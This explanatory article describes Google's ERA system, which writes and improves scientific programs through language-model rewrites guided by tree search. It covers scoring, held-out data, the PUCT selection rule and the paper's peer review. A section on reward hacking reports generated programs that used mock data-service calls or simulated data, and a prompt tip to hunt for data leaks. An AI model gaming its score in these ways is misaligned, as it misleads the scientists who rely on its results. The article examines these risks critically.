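# How Google's ERA system writes scientific software with language models and tree search

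## What ERA is and the terms needed to follow it

Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is a Google system that writes and improves computer programs for scientific research. A scientist supplies a problem, some data and a way to grade programs that attempt to solve it. ERA writes a program, runs it, grades it and rewrites it, repeating this for several hundred versions or more (up to 2,000 in the published searches). The scientist gets the version with the best grade, as ordinary Python code that anyone can read and run.

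Qian-Ze Zhu, a Harvard PhD student who worked on the project, used ERA on the brain of a larval zebrafish. A microscope had filmed the brain for two hours while the animal saw a series of visual patterns, and the processed film gave a trace of activity for each of 71,721 neurons. The team wanted a program that takes four time steps of this activity and predicts up to 32 steps that follow, according to the Nature paper on ERA, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026). Nobody knows in advance which program will predict best, but any program is easy to score by running it, comparing its predictions with the recorded activity, and averaging the size of the errors. ERA can use this score to tell better programs from worse ones. Zhu said in *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific Research*, an article from Harvard's engineering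 school (SEAS), that a method which might once have taken a week to implement can now run in parallel with others in a few hours.

### Empirical software and scorable tasks

In the preprint of the same title, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) call a program of this kind *empirical software*: software that someone writes to maximise a measurable quality score, typically its fit to existing observations. A *scorable task* is a problem that empirical software can solve. In practice this means that a computer can run a candidate program and return a number saying how good it is. (Where a low number is good, as with prediction error, one only has to flip the sign.)

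People often judge conventional software only by whether it functions correctly. A payroll program, for example, either pays people the right amount or has a bug. A forecasting program can only be more or less accurate, and it can usually be improved. Dorfman and Brenner (2025) draw the same contrast in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance*, Google's announcement of the system.

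Weather models contain a good example. They cannot follow every cloud and gust, so they include components that approximate what happens inside a vertical column of the atmosphere, and modellers can tune those approximations against observations. Another example is protein structure prediction, in which a program uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict the shape it folds into, and researchers can compare the prediction with a shape measured in the laboratory. Aygün and colleagues also mention a detector of deforestation in satellite data, which one of them uses in research, and they say that three Nobel Prizes in Chemistry owe something to empirical software. Protein structure prediction, recognized in 2024, fits the definition very well, but density functional theory, recognized in 1998, fits less well because it is primarily a theory about electrons, from which the programs were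 developed.

One referee, whose report appears in Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026), wrote that the two new terms looked like "window dressing" for what is basically a search among programs that starts with some knowledge of the field. The authors replied that the terms describe where the system applies. They argued that earlier program search mostly produced short mathematical rules or isolated pieces of code, whereas ERA writes entire pipelines that process large datasets and train neural networks. Both points can be right. The terms add nothing to the algorithm, and a reader who thinks of it as "program search" will not go far wrong. But the terms do help show which scientific problems ERA can take on, namely those for which somebody can write down a score.

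The case for automating this work is that doing it by hand is slow. Aygün and colleagues argue that scorable tasks turn up in almost every branch of science, and that writing software for them is tedious and often takes years. A researcher who needs weeks to code one approach will not code thirty, so choices such as the statistical method or the noise correction tend to come from intuition or convenience, usually without a systematic search through the alternatives. If this is right, researchers in many sciences have more ideas than they have time to test.

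At first the authors supported this claim only with their own combined experience, and a referee complained that they had no data on slowness. They then cited *How Do Scientists Develop and Use Scientific Software?*, a survey by Hannay, Langtangen and colleagues (2012) that had been presented at a workshop in 2009. The 1,972 respondents with usable answers, collected in late 2008, spent on average about 30% of their working time developing scientific software and about 40% using it. (The reply to the referee gives the first figure as "over 30%".) More than half also said they spent more time on development than ten years before. Hannay and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, bulletin boards and a science magazine, so scientists who care about programming were probably more likely to answer, and the survey predates language models that write code. More importantly, it did not measure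 how many ideas went untested for lack of a program. That step of the argument still rests on the authors' experience, though most people who have written research code would probably agree with it.

### The loop

ERA starts each round by assembling a *prompt*, a text that describes the problem, the scoring metric and the data, and includes an existing program with its score. A language model uses this prompt to write a new version of the program. ERA runs the new version in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for generated code, and obtains a score. It stores the program as a *node*, with its score and a link to the program it was rewritten from, so the nodes form a tree. ERA then uses a selection rule to choose which node to rewrite next, favouring high scores but sometimes choosing programs it has rarely tried to improve. The chosen program goes into the next prompt.

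Since ERA keeps every version, it can return to an old one when a promising line of revisions stops improving. Even so, Aygün and colleagues found that the best score levels off after roughly 300 to 1,000 nodes. Each 500-node search on their gene data took about seven hours.

The *language model* writes the programs. It is trained on a very large amount of text and code, and it produces new text or code in answer to a prompt. Its output is partly random, so the same prompt gives a different program each time, and some of these are better than others. It also follows instructions fairly closely, so a scientist can paste in the description of a published method and get code that uses it. ERA uses a ready-made language model that does not have to learn anything during the search, because the program in the prompt is what improves from round to round.

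For the main experiments, the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models in 2025. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro brought only modest gains, and the team told the referees that these were not worth the cost. By the time the paper came out, the team was describing a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the state of the art, so the main results come from a model well behind the best of 2026.

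### Training, validation and held-out data

Many of the programs ERA writes also learn from data. The zebrafish program, for instance, contains a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. *Training* means adjusting those numbers until the output fits a set of examples, the training data. So fitting happens both inside these programs and in ERA's search across programs.

A program overfits when it scores well by fitting chance patterns in the data it was given, and then does badly on new data. Trying hundreds of programs on the same data makes this worse, because a few will score highest partly by luck. The remedy is to keep some of the data back.

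The single-cell experiment, in which the task was to merge measurements of gene activity from different laboratories, shows the division most clearly. For each published method, the team ran three independent searches, in which ERA scored its programs on 20,000 cells of training data. The team took the best program from each search, then chose one of the three using another 20,000 cells as *validation data*, meaning data for choosing among finished programs. Finally, they tested the chosen program on *held-out data*, which had played no part in the search or the choice. The held-out data consisted of six public datasets with 1,747,937 cells in total.

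Other experiments split the data differently. For the zebrafish, 70% of the recording under each visual condition went to training, 10% to validation and 20% to the final test, and the score on the validation portion also guided the search. For a task on difficult integrals, the team had only 38 problems, which they split at random into 19 for the search and 19 for the test. So "validation" does not always mean the same thing in the ERA results, and a score on validation data deserves less trust than one on held-out data. The authors told the referees that they had kept the test results well away from the part of the system that optimises code. But if the score measures the wrong thing, a program can do well even on held-out data and still be of no use to the scientist.

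A *public leaderboard* helps show whether a held-out score is good by ranking programs or predictions from many teams, usually on a website, with the same score on the same task. Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, runs many leaderboards. The ERA team spent about six months developing the system on Kaggle competitions, and their benchmark of 16 beginner-friendly ones let them see where ERA's programs would rank among thousands of human entrants. Because the team tuned the design to do well on Kaggle, the results there are a poor test of ERA, and its results on scientific problems with the same design are a better one. A leaderboard rank also holds only for a certain date. The time-series comparison, for example, uses the rankings of 18 May 2025, and stronger entries have appeared since.

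The scientific problems come from six fields: genomics, public health, satellite image analysis, neuroscience, time-series forecasting and numerical analysis. The authors looked for tasks that mattered to some group of scientists, had seen slow recent progress, and would be useful to at least one co-author. This is a sensible way to choose problems, but it doesn't produce a random sample of scorable tasks. The problems in all six fields came with a score that was ready-made or easy to define.

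### Publication and team

Google announced the system, then unnamed, on 9 September 2025, when the preprint came out. The review file published by Nature shows that the paper's claims were toned down over two rounds of review. "Superhuman" performance became "expert-level", a "revolutionary" acceleration of science became a "significant" one, and the claim to the state of the art in time-series forecasting was removed from the abstract. In the second round, one referee still recommended against publication, mainly because the paper referred to solving scientific problems when most of its evidence concerned predictive modelling. In his letter of 30 April 2026 responding to these objections, Michael Brenner, the corresponding author, told the editor that Google had "finally decided on a name", Empirical Research Assistance (ERA).

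Nature published the paper on 19 May 2026, the same day as the science announcements at I/O, Google's yearly developer conference. There, Kohli and Matias introduced a set of research tools in *Gemini for Science*. One of the tools, Computational Discovery, is a prototype built partly on ERA.

All 42 of the paper's authors list a Google affiliation. Four also list Harvard: Brenner, a professor of applied mathematics and physics, and the PhD students Zhu, Ryan Krueger and Sarah Martinson. According to Harvard SEAS, the students contributed as student researchers at Google while working in Brenner's group. Brenner co-led the project with Shibl Mourad of Google DeepMind. He did so as a Catalyst Professor, a position Harvard created to let senior faculty hold research roles at outside companies. In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) call the system "Google-developed"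 and credit Eser Aygün, Gheorghe Comanici and Mourad, all at Google DeepMind, with leading the algorithm work.

ERA is therefore a Google project, and one of its two leaders is a Harvard professor. The Google employees among the authors declare that they own stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company. They also ran most of the comparisons in which ERA outperforms the alternatives. This is one reason it matters that the benchmarks are public and that the team has released its best programs for others to run.

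## What the scientist supplies: the prompt, the test program and the score

To use ERA on a new problem, a scientist writes a prompt and a test program that scores the resulting code. Both can be short. Choosing the score is the hard part, because ERA will improve whatever the score measures, even if that isn't what the scientist wanted.

### The prompt

The simplest prompts are those for the Kaggle competitions on which the team developed ERA. Aygün and colleagues print one in their supplement, for a contest to predict machine failures. It specifies Python code, allows any kind of model, and gives the metric. The metric is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a machine that failed got a higher predicted risk than one that didn't. The prompt also shows the file format that Kaggle expects and a few lines from each data file, but it contains no hint about how to predict machine failures.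 ERA adds the previous attempt to the prompt.

The COVID-19 prompt gives the model a smaller job, which is to write a single function that takes past hospital admissions and returns forecasts. The starting code makes a crude forecast, always predicting the average of the past values. As printed, it also calls the NumPy library without importing it, so it would crash unless the sandbox had already loaded NumPy. Along with the function, the model writes a list of settings to try. The scientist's own code scores each setting and returns a summary. The prompt instructs the model to leave that testing alone, so the model does not control the code that splits the data and computes the score.

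The COVID-19 template also has a slot for advice, which the team filled with short descriptions of published forecasting methods. Aygün and colleagues report that the prompt for the single-cell task includes the code that computes the evaluation metrics, which shows the model exactly how the sandbox will score its program. The prompt for the integrals contains images.

### The sandbox

Each COVID-19 program took 1.2 minutes on average to run in the sandbox on an ordinary processor, while each zebrafish program took more than three hours on a graphics processor. ERA includes the score and the program's output logs in later prompts, and the logs give the model some information about what happened during the run.

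In the supplement's search trees, many programs have a score of minus infinity, including about a third of the first 100 in a satellite-image search and about a tenth of the first 100 in the search on integrals. Aygün and colleagues don't explain this score, but it almost certainly marks programs that crashed, ran out of time or returned something unusable. It ranks them below every program that works, so ERA has little reason to build on them, and a crash wastes only one attempt.

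### A complete example: integrals that SciPy gets wrong

The integral of a function is the area under its curve, with areas below the axis counted as negative. Python users usually compute integrals with quad(), a function in the SciPy library that relies on routines from the 1980s. It estimates the area from the curve's values at selected points. If the range is infinite, quad() first squeezes it into a finite one. For a curve that oscillates forever, the squeezing crowds infinitely many oscillations into one end, and the selected points can miss most of them.

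The ERA team wanted a better general-purpose version of quad(). They started with a long list of integrals and their exact answers from a standard reference book. Gemini translated the formulas into code and picked random values for the free parameters. People checked the results by hand, which limited how many integrals the team could use. The team then kept only the integrals for which quad() estimated an error of at most 2% but the actual error was larger than the estimate. These failures are serious because the user gets a wrong answer with no warning. The 38 remaining integrals all have oscillating integrands and infinite upper limits. The team used half for the search and half for the test.

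For each integral, the score was

score = −log(1 + |program's answer − true answer| / |true answer|)

A perfect answer scores 0, and any error makes the score negative. The logarithm keeps one very bad answer from dominating the total. The supplement doesn't specify the logarithm's base or how the 19 scores are combined, but a total of exactly −19 appears repeatedly in the search tree. This is consistent with adding base-2 logarithms over the 19 integrals. A program that always answers 0 has a relative error of 1 on each integral, so it scores −log₂(1 + 1) = −1 on each.

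ERA began with a bare call to quad() and wrote about 1,000 programs. An early one scored −27.8. Program 59 reached −6.7 by converting infinite ranges to finite ones before integrating, and program 161 reached −4.3 with a different conversion. Program 411 dropped the conversions that were causing trouble, relied on a method for summing slowly converging series, and scored −2.09. Program 687 reached −0.88, and the best program scored only slightly higher, at −0.85.

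The best program cuts the infinite range into finite segments and runs quad() on each one. To add up the endless list of areas, it uses Euler's transformation, a technique of repeated averaging. The first integral in the training half, the area under sin(x²) from zero to infinity, shows why this works. If we cut the range wherever the curve crosses zero, the areas alternate between positive and negative and shrink slowly, so the running total swings above and below the true value of about 0.6267. The first row below shows the total after each of the first six segments, and every later row averages neighbouring numbers in the row above.

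| Step | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0.8948 | 0.4304 | 0.7883 | 0.4862 | 0.7524 | 0.5117 |
| Averaged once | 0.6626 | 0.6093 | 0.6373 | 0.6193 | 0.6321 | |
| Twice | 0.6360 | 0.6233 | 0.6283 | 0.6257 | | |
| Three times | 0.6296 | 0.6258 | 0.6270 | | | |
| Four times | 0.6277 | 0.6264 | | | | |
| Five times | 0.6271 | | | | | |

Neighbouring totals are wrong in opposite directions by nearly the same amount, so averaging them cancels most of the error. After six segments, the plain total is still 18% too low, which would score −0.24. The averaged value is off by 0.06% and would score about −0.001. ERA's program can instead make its segments grow geometrically in length to cover the tail faster. Where the segment boundaries miss the zero crossings, the totals may not alternate as regularly between too high and too low, and averaging becomes less reliable.

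The program came within 3% of the true answer on 17 of the 19 held-out integrals, whereas quad() gets all 19 wrong. That is a clear improvement, but 19 integrals is a small test. If they were a random sample of such integrals, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 99%. The two halves also come from the same book, and the printed lists seem to share one formula, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of integral.

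An error of 3% is also large for numerical integration, where users normally expect many correct digits. I think the score explains much of this. → 

Cutting one integral's error from 3% to 0.003% raises the score by only 0.04 points, while fixing an answer of 0 raises it by a whole point. A search guided by this score therefore strongly favors removing gross failures over improving precision.

The program always tries quad() first and switches to segments only when quad() reports a large error, returns an invalid number or crashes. Ordinary integrals therefore give the same results as before, and Aygün and colleagues suggest that the program could simply replace quad(). But the team picked the integrals for this task because quad() reported small errors on them, so the new program must apply a stricter test or call quad() with different settings. If a wrong answer from quad() passes that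 test, the program still returns it.

### Turning a goal into one number

In the review file published by Nature, a referee complained that the paper left scoring to the user without explaining how to do it. The authors agreed and added a discussion of the problem. They wrote that outside standard benchmarks, inventing a score takes expertise and creativity, and the first attempt may well fail. If the search produces a program that scores well without meeting the real goal, the scientist changes the score. In a problem about cosmic strings, the score compared proposed formulas with numerical calculations at random parameter values.

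The choice of score also limits what the finished program can do. In the time-series task, ERA's programs predict a single value for each future time because the score was calculated only from single values. When a referee asked how well the programs did on a metric for probabilities, the authors replied that they would have to run the computationally intensive search again to find a program that predicts probabilities.

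The score leaves out some requirements. The single-cell searches ran on 20,000 cells, so they did not penalize programs that needed too much memory or time on larger datasets. The final benchmark is much larger and consists of 78 measurements, with each failure counted as zero. ERA wrote three programs based on BBKNN, a published method. One became the best in the study, but the worst of the three completed only 30 of the 78 measurements. Aygün and colleagues note that their procedure did not select against such failures. A scientist who plans to use a program on large data should probably score it on large data at least occasionally, even though this slows the search.

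### Lucky winners

Luck can inflate the best score in a long search. If ERA wrote 500 programs, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and chance shifted each score by about one percentage point (one standard deviation), most would score between 79% and 81%. The best would score about 83%, because the highest of 500 draws from a normal distribution is about 3 standard deviations above the average. On new data, that program would score around 80%.

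A longer search makes this only slightly worse. The best of 100 such programs looks about 2.5 standard deviations too good, and the best of 2,000 about 3.4. Scoring on more data reduces the noise, which helps more than shortening the search.

Chance could affect scores less or more in ERA's searches than in this calculation. Programs that run on the same data share some of the same random error, so one is less likely to outscore the others by chance. But ERA also rewrites its high-scoring programs, so if one scored well by fitting a quirk of the data, its descendants can fit the same quirk.

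In the single-cell and COVID-19 tasks, the winning programs were evaluated on data held out from the search. For the satellite-image task, the supplement mentions only a training portion and a test portion of 420 images, so the test images may also have guided the search. If they did, luck probably added little to the winner's score, because hundreds of programs in the printed tree scored around 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best scored 0.815. The best published method in the team's comparison scored 0.762.

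Selection bias can also return after the search. The team tested 87 finished single-cell methods on the same six held-out datasets, so the top method's score may be partly luck. With more than 1.7 million cells, chance differences between individual cells matter little, but with only six datasets, the top method could still happen to suit those datasets better than others.

### Reward hacking

Held-out data won't expose a flaw in the score itself. One referee warned that systems like ERA could engage in *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, or could exploit spurious correlations, patterns that happen to hold in the available data but fail elsewhere. The referee found the lack of discussion of these risks "concerning".

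In their reply, which Nature published, the authors accepted that the risk was real. Their main answer was that a person must read the code and check that the score is fair. They had done this for the paper's examples, and said it took far less time than inventing the methods would have. They also promised another referee a section on limitations that would cover reward hacking, but the paper's main text has no such section. It does have a paragraph on a different risk, that ERA lets people with less expertise run advanced models in sensitive fields.

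Reading the code is a good way to catch crude cheating, such as answers typed into the program, but it is less effective at catching spurious correlations. Many of ERA's programs train neural networks, and their code shows the structure of a network but not which patterns it learned from the data. In a later study of a simulated zebrafish, unconstrained searches produced programs that relied on statistical shortcuts.

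The team's inspection of the COVID-19 programs shows why somebody should read the code as well as the scores. One program was supposed to combine genomic and wastewater data but used mock calls to outside data services, and another simulated the external data it needed. The inspectors noted both facts and still judged that the programs followed their instructions. Neither case was necessarily cheating, but a scientist who saw only the scores could easily think the programs had tested the value of real wastewater or behavioural data.

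Advice in the prompt can also encourage gaming. One set of Kaggle tips included an instruction to "investigate the data for potential leaks", meaning places where the data reveal the answers. Finding a leak is a familiar way to climb a competition leaderboard, but a program that depends on one is useless in research. Scientists should therefore leave this tip out of their prompts or turn it into a prohibition.

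Plots of a program's output can reveal problems that are hard to see in its code. Another referee pointed out that a forecaster could improve its score a lot in some periods of the epidemic just by predicting a low constant number with little uncertainty. (One of ERA's COVID-19 programs does have a setting that pulls its forecasts towards zero.) The referee asked to see the forecasts next to the real admissions. The authors added plots and said that ERA's programs followed the changing trends better than the official combined forecast. The referee saw forecasts that were nearly straight or fairly flat, and thought the clearest advantage was that their uncertainty ranges were narrower and still usually contained the true number, which is a real improvement but a different one from what the authors described.

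## How the tree search picks which program to rewrite

Once ERA has scored a program, it must choose which stored program to give the language model next. It uses a rule called PUCT ("predictor + upper confidence bound applied to trees"), which ranks the programs by score and adds a bonus for those that have had few attempts. Without the bonus, ERA could use hundreds of attempts on the best program even if the model can't improve it any further. ERA still favors high scores because spreading its attempts evenly would waste most of them on poor programs.

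### Algorithm 1

Aygün and colleagues set out the search as Algorithm 1. In plain words, it has these steps:

1. Put the starting program in the tree, run it, record its score and set its visit count to 1.
2. Compute a value for every program in the tree and choose the program with the largest value.
3. Have the language model rewrite the chosen program once.
4. Run the new program in the sandbox and score it.
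5. Add the new program to the tree as a child of the chosen one, with a visit count of 1.
6. Add 1 to the visit count of the chosen program and of every program above it, up to the root.
7. Go back to step 2 until the search has written as many programs as the user allowed, then return the one with the best score.

The value of a program u in step 2 is

value(u) = RankScore(u) + c · (1/|T|) · √N_total / (1 + V(u))

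Here |T| is the number of programs in the tree, V(u) is the visit count of u, and N_total is the sum of all visit counts. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus. RankScore(u) depends only on u's rank. The calculations below use (rank − 1)/(|T| − 1), counting ranks from the bottom, so the worst program gets 0 and the best gets 1. They assume no two programs have the same score.

A program's visit count includes all of its descendants. Suppose ERA rewrites a program once, and the result is so good that the next 199 programs all descend from it. The original program then has a visit count of 201, although the language model has rewritten it only once. The bonus therefore depends on how many programs descend from the original, not just on how often it was rewritten directly, and ERA is less likely to return to the ancestor of a line it has already explored at length.

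### Why ranks, and why c = 1

Scores have very different ranges on different tasks. They spanned about 27 points in the search on integrals, whereas the good satellite-image programs differed by only a few hundredths of a point. If ERA added its bonus to these scores, a bonus of 0.1 would hardly matter for the integrals but would outweigh nearly every difference between the good satellite programs, so someone would have to find a new c for each task. Rank scores always run from 0 to 1, so the same c can work for every task. Ranking also works when some programs score minus infinity, whereas rescaling the raw scores would not.

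The disadvantage is that ranks don't reflect the size of an improvement. Late in the search on integrals, one program raised the best score by more than a point and the eventual winner raised it by only 0.03, but each just took first place. Where many programs have nearly equal scores, as in the satellite task, a tiny difference due to chance can move a program up or down by dozens of places.

Failed programs are ranked too, so if a third of the programs in a tree crashed, the worst working program has a rank score of about a third. This puts the working programs closer together in rank score, so the bonus has a little more effect on which of them is chosen.

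According to the review file that Nature published, the authors told a referee that they had spent some time optimising c on the Kaggle benchmark and then used c = 1 throughout. Their reply gives no results for other values, so it is hard to say how much the choice matters. They didn't tune c separately for each scientific task, which would have made the comparisons with other methods less fair.

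With c = 0, ERA would always rewrite the best program so far. The same referee asked what would have happened under that policy, or if ERA had always rewritten the newest program, and suggested checking the existing search trees. Those trees could show how often ERA's choices differed from either policy, but not which programs the language model would have written instead. The authors responded by comparing ERA with best-of-N, in which the attempts are independent. They told another referee that tree search had also done significantly better than greedy algorithms, but gave no figures for the greedy algorithms.

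### A small tree

Suppose the starting program scores 0.60 and has two children, a with 0.65 and b with 0.62. Program a has a child of its own, c, which scores 0.70. (This program c has nothing to do with the constant, which stays at 1.)

The visit counts are 4 for the root, 2 for a, and 1 each for b and c. They add up to 8, so each node's bonus is 0.707 (√8/4) divided by one plus its visit count.

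| Program | Score | Rank score | Visit count | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.60 | 0 | 4 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| a | 0.65 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.236 | 0.902 |
| b | 0.62 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.354 | 0.687 |
| c | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.354 | 1.354 |

ERA picks c, which has the best score and no children yet. Suppose the language model rewrites c and the new program, d, scores only 0.68. ERA recalculates every value and picks c again. The second rewrite, e, scores 0.69, and ERA still picks c, but by a small margin. The third rewrite, f, scores 0.66. The table below gives the values at each point, with the chosen program in bold.

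| Programs in tree | Root | a | b | c | d (0.68) | e (0.69) | f (0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.69 | **1.35** | | | |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.60 | **1.23** | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.53 | **1.17** | 0.93 | 1.13 | |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.13 | 0.99 | **1.15** | 0.82 |

After three failed rewrites of c, ERA tries e, which scores slightly lower but has not been rewritten yet. If the rewrite of e scores above 0.70, it ranks first and ERA rewrites it next. If it scores 0.67, ERA goes back to c for a fourth attempt.

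By the last row, b has a higher value than a, even though a has the better score. The language model has rewritten a only once, but a's bonus is nearly gone because a is the ancestor of c, d, e and f.

The constant determines how soon ERA stops rewriting c. With a constant of 2, ERA would have moved to e after two failures instead of three, and with 0.5 it would still be rewriting c after the third.

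### How exploration changes as the tree grows

The sum of the visit counts has a simple form. A program adds 1 to its own visit count and 1 to that of each of its ancestors. If it is d steps below the root, it has d ancestors and adds d + 1 in total. Summing over the tree gives

N_total = |T| · (mean depth + 1)

A program without children has a visit count of 1, so with c = 1 its bonus is

√N_total / (2|T|) = ½ · √((mean depth + 1)/|T|)

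The four programs in the tree have depths 0, 1, 1 and 2, with a mean of 1, so the formula gives ½ · √(2/4) = 0.354, as in the first table.

The bonus therefore shrinks as the tree grows, unless the mean depth grows just as fast. Real search trees fall between two extremes. If every program is a child of the root, the mean depth stays close to 1, and the bonus in a tree of 500 programs is about 0.03. If the tree is a single chain, the bonus levels off at about 0.35 as the chain grows.

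But the gap between neighbouring ranks shrinks even faster. In a tree of 500 programs, one place in the ranking is worth 1/499, or about 0.002. The table below shows how many places the bonus is worth at an assumed mean depth of 9, chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Programs in tree | Bonus of a program without children | Worth in places | Share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.158 | 16 | 16% |
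| 500 | 0.071 | 35 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 50 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.035 | 71 | 4% |

As the search goes on, ERA can choose from more untried programs near the top, but they make up a smaller share of the tree.

As the tree grows, ERA also becomes quicker to leave a program that isn't improving. At the start, if no rewrite beats the starting program, ERA rewrites that program six times before moving to the best of its children. In the small tree, it left c after three failures. In a tree of 500 programs with a mean depth of 9, one failure is enough if the second-ranked program has no children yet. ERA would then try about eleven next-ranked programs without children before returning to the best one. This makes sense because a large tree usually has many programs almost as good as the best, and one of them may be easier to improve.

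The published COVID-19 tree appears to have eight roots because the figure leaves out the real root, as the authors explained to a referee. ERA therefore rewrote the starting program eight times in that search, which could easily happen if several early rewrites crashed or scored worse than the starting code.

The formula also limits how far down the ranking ERA can pick. The best program always has a value above 1, because its rank score is 1 and its bonus is positive. Any other program needs a large enough bonus to make up for its lower rank score. In a tree of two or more programs, the largest possible bonus is 0.433, which occurs for a root with one child. With c = 1, ERA therefore never picks a program in the lower half of the ranking. The limit is far stricter in large trees, as the last column of the table shows.

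The selection rule doesn't guarantee that the search will find every good solution, however long it runs. One referee thought the preprint suggested it would, because it credited ERA's performance to its ability to search "exhaustively and tirelessly". A new approach whose first version ranks in the lower half gets no second attempt unless enough later programs score even worse and push it up the ranking. This is a weakness because good ideas often start with a poor first implementation. The language model can make up for some of this by switching to a completely different method when it rewrites a high-ranking program. Running a separate search for each research idea also helps, since an idea that scores poorly at first then doesn't have to compete with a method that is already polished.

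### AlphaZero and Flat UCB

PUCT is best known from programs that play games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, uses it to decide which moves to examine. At each position, AlphaZero gives every legal move the value

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines examined after that move, and P is the probability that a neural network gives the move before any search. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried the move. AlphaZero follows the move with the highest value and repeats this at each position until it reaches one it hasn't examined. A neural network then estimates who is winning there, and AlphaZero uses the estimate to update Q for every move on the path.

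ERA keeps the form of this formula but changes most of its inputs. It compares all the programs in the tree at once and can jump to any of them, rather than working down from the root. AlphaZero has to start at the root because it must choose a move in the current position, and a strong position ten moves later is useless if the opponent can avoid it. ERA has no opponent, and the scientist can take the best program wherever it is in the tree.

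For the same reason, ERA passes visit counts up the tree but not scores. In the small example, c scored 0.70 and its three children scored less. If ERA averaged scores as AlphaZero does, c's score would drop to about 0.68. That would make no sense for software, because lower-scoring rewrites don't make c itself any worse.

Traditional Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a position with rollouts, which are quick random games played to the end. AlphaZero, which comes from the same family of methods, replaced the rollouts with a neural network. ERA needs neither, since running a program gives its score directly. ERA's randomness comes from the language model, and the search picks which program to rewrite without any randomness, though one referee described ERA as Monte Carlo tree search.

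ERA also has no learned prior. AlphaZero uses a network trained on millions of games to estimate which moves are promising, whereas ERA gives every program the same prior, 1/|T|. In AlphaZero, the prior P stays fixed while N grows, so the bonus for a neglected move keeps rising until the search tries it. In ERA, each new program lowers the prior of all the others, so the bonus shrinks and low-ranking programs can stay neglected permanently. A model trained to predict which programs have room for improvement might do better than a flat prior.

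Aygün and colleagues call their version Flat UCB Tree Search. UCB, or upper confidence bound, is a family of rules for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs, such as a row of slot machines. A gambler using UCB scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a margin for uncertainty, which is wide for machines with few plays. A flat version treats all the options in a tree as one row of machines, which is roughly what ERA does when it compares every program at once.

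Playing a slot machine again improves the estimate of its payout, but picking a program again doesn't refine that program's score, because ERA gets a new program with its own score. So ERA's bonus isn't really a margin for uncertainty, and the mathematical guarantees known for UCB don't apply. Averaging would correct lucky results over time, whereas a program in ERA's tree that scored well by luck keeps its score for the rest of the search.

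### Beam search and evolution strategies

A referee found the description of the search too vague and asked whether it resembled beam search or a (1+5) evolution strategy. Both are simple to run on the small tree.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best candidates on each level of the tree, expands all of them, and discards the rest. With two candidates per level, it would keep a and b and make as many attempts on b as on a, while ERA made none on b. After expanding c, beam search would move on to c's three children, even though all of them are worse than c. ERA can keep expanding c for as long as c looks worth another attempt.

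A (1+λ) evolution strategy has one parent at a time. It makes λ children, and the best of the parent and its children becomes the next parent. With λ = 3 and c as the parent, the children score 0.68, 0.69 and 0.66. None beats c, so the next three attempts also start from c. This continues until a child beats c, which may never happen. Given the same three children, ERA would move on to the one that scored 0.69.

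Most evolutionary systems that use language models keep more than one parent. ERA's developers told the referees that these systems lose any program that doesn't survive a round of selection, whereas ERA keeps its full history and can go back to any point in it. ERA does store every program, but its rule can only pick those near the top of the ranking, so in practice it also drops most of them. It never drops them permanently, though, and can return to a high-ranking program hundreds of steps later.

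### The released code

When the paper first went to referees, the team had published the programs ERA wrote but not the code for the search. Several referees objected. One pointed out that this went against *Nature*'s rules on sharing code, but called it a downside and not a reason for rejection. Another thought the published pseudocode was clear enough for anyone to write the search from scratch.

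The authors supplied a reference implementation with their reply of 23 February 2026 and said it would let others replicate the paper's results. The file from Nature shows that the referees disagreed about it in the second round. Referee 4 ran the basic example easily after changing one line so that the output file would save, but doubted that anyone could reproduce the results without all the prompts and settings for the language model. Referee 7 hadn't run the code but judged it sufficient for applying the method to new problems. Referee 1 wrote that the results were not reproducible, because the code imported packages that weren't public and came without instructions or examples.

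Referee 6 was "extremely concerned". According to its own description, the code was a generic implementation of Flat UCB, which the referee said added nothing to what was freely available. The accompanying notebook seemed only to sample from a language model with a single prompt. The referee listed missing parts, including the code that builds the prompts, the sandbox, the recombination of methods and the test programs for the six benchmarks. The referee asked the authors to release the full system or explain which parts they couldn't release and why.

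On 30 April 2026, the authors answered Referee 1 in one sentence, saying they had submitted a capsule with code and examples on Code Ocean, a site that hosts research code in a form others can run. Referee 1 may not have seen the capsule, which would explain why Referee 4 found a README and an example and Referee 1 found neither. The reply does not answer Referee 6. In his covering letter, Brenner told the editor that he would start moving the code from the capsule to GitHub.

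Referee 1 also remarked that the code was very short, but its length doesn't suggest that anything is missing from the search. Algorithm 1 takes only a few dozen lines of Python, and the authors described it as the most minimal version that reached their results on Kaggle. Referee 6's objection is harder to dismiss, because the authors told the referees that the paper's main novelty was what the system achieved across the sciences, not the algorithm. If so, the prompts and test programs behind those achievements matter more than the search code.

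The official repository, Google Research's *ERA*, implements Algorithm 1 in a file called futs.py. The user supplies two functions, one that has a language model rewrite a program and one that runs and scores the result. The repository now also has a complete example that applies ERA to a Kaggle competition on Californian house prices, which anyone with Python and a key for Google's Gemini models can run. It includes example notebooks for two scientific tasks and a link to the programs that ERA wrote in the experiments. A GitHub user's copy of a later version, Achuan-2's *ERA*, also has a folder on applications from eight papers, in fields such as hydrology and economics.

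This is enough for a scientist to use the search on a new problem, which was one of Referee 6's two demands. The other, making the paper's experiments reproducible, is not fully met because the README has notebooks for only two scientific tasks, and the paper has six.

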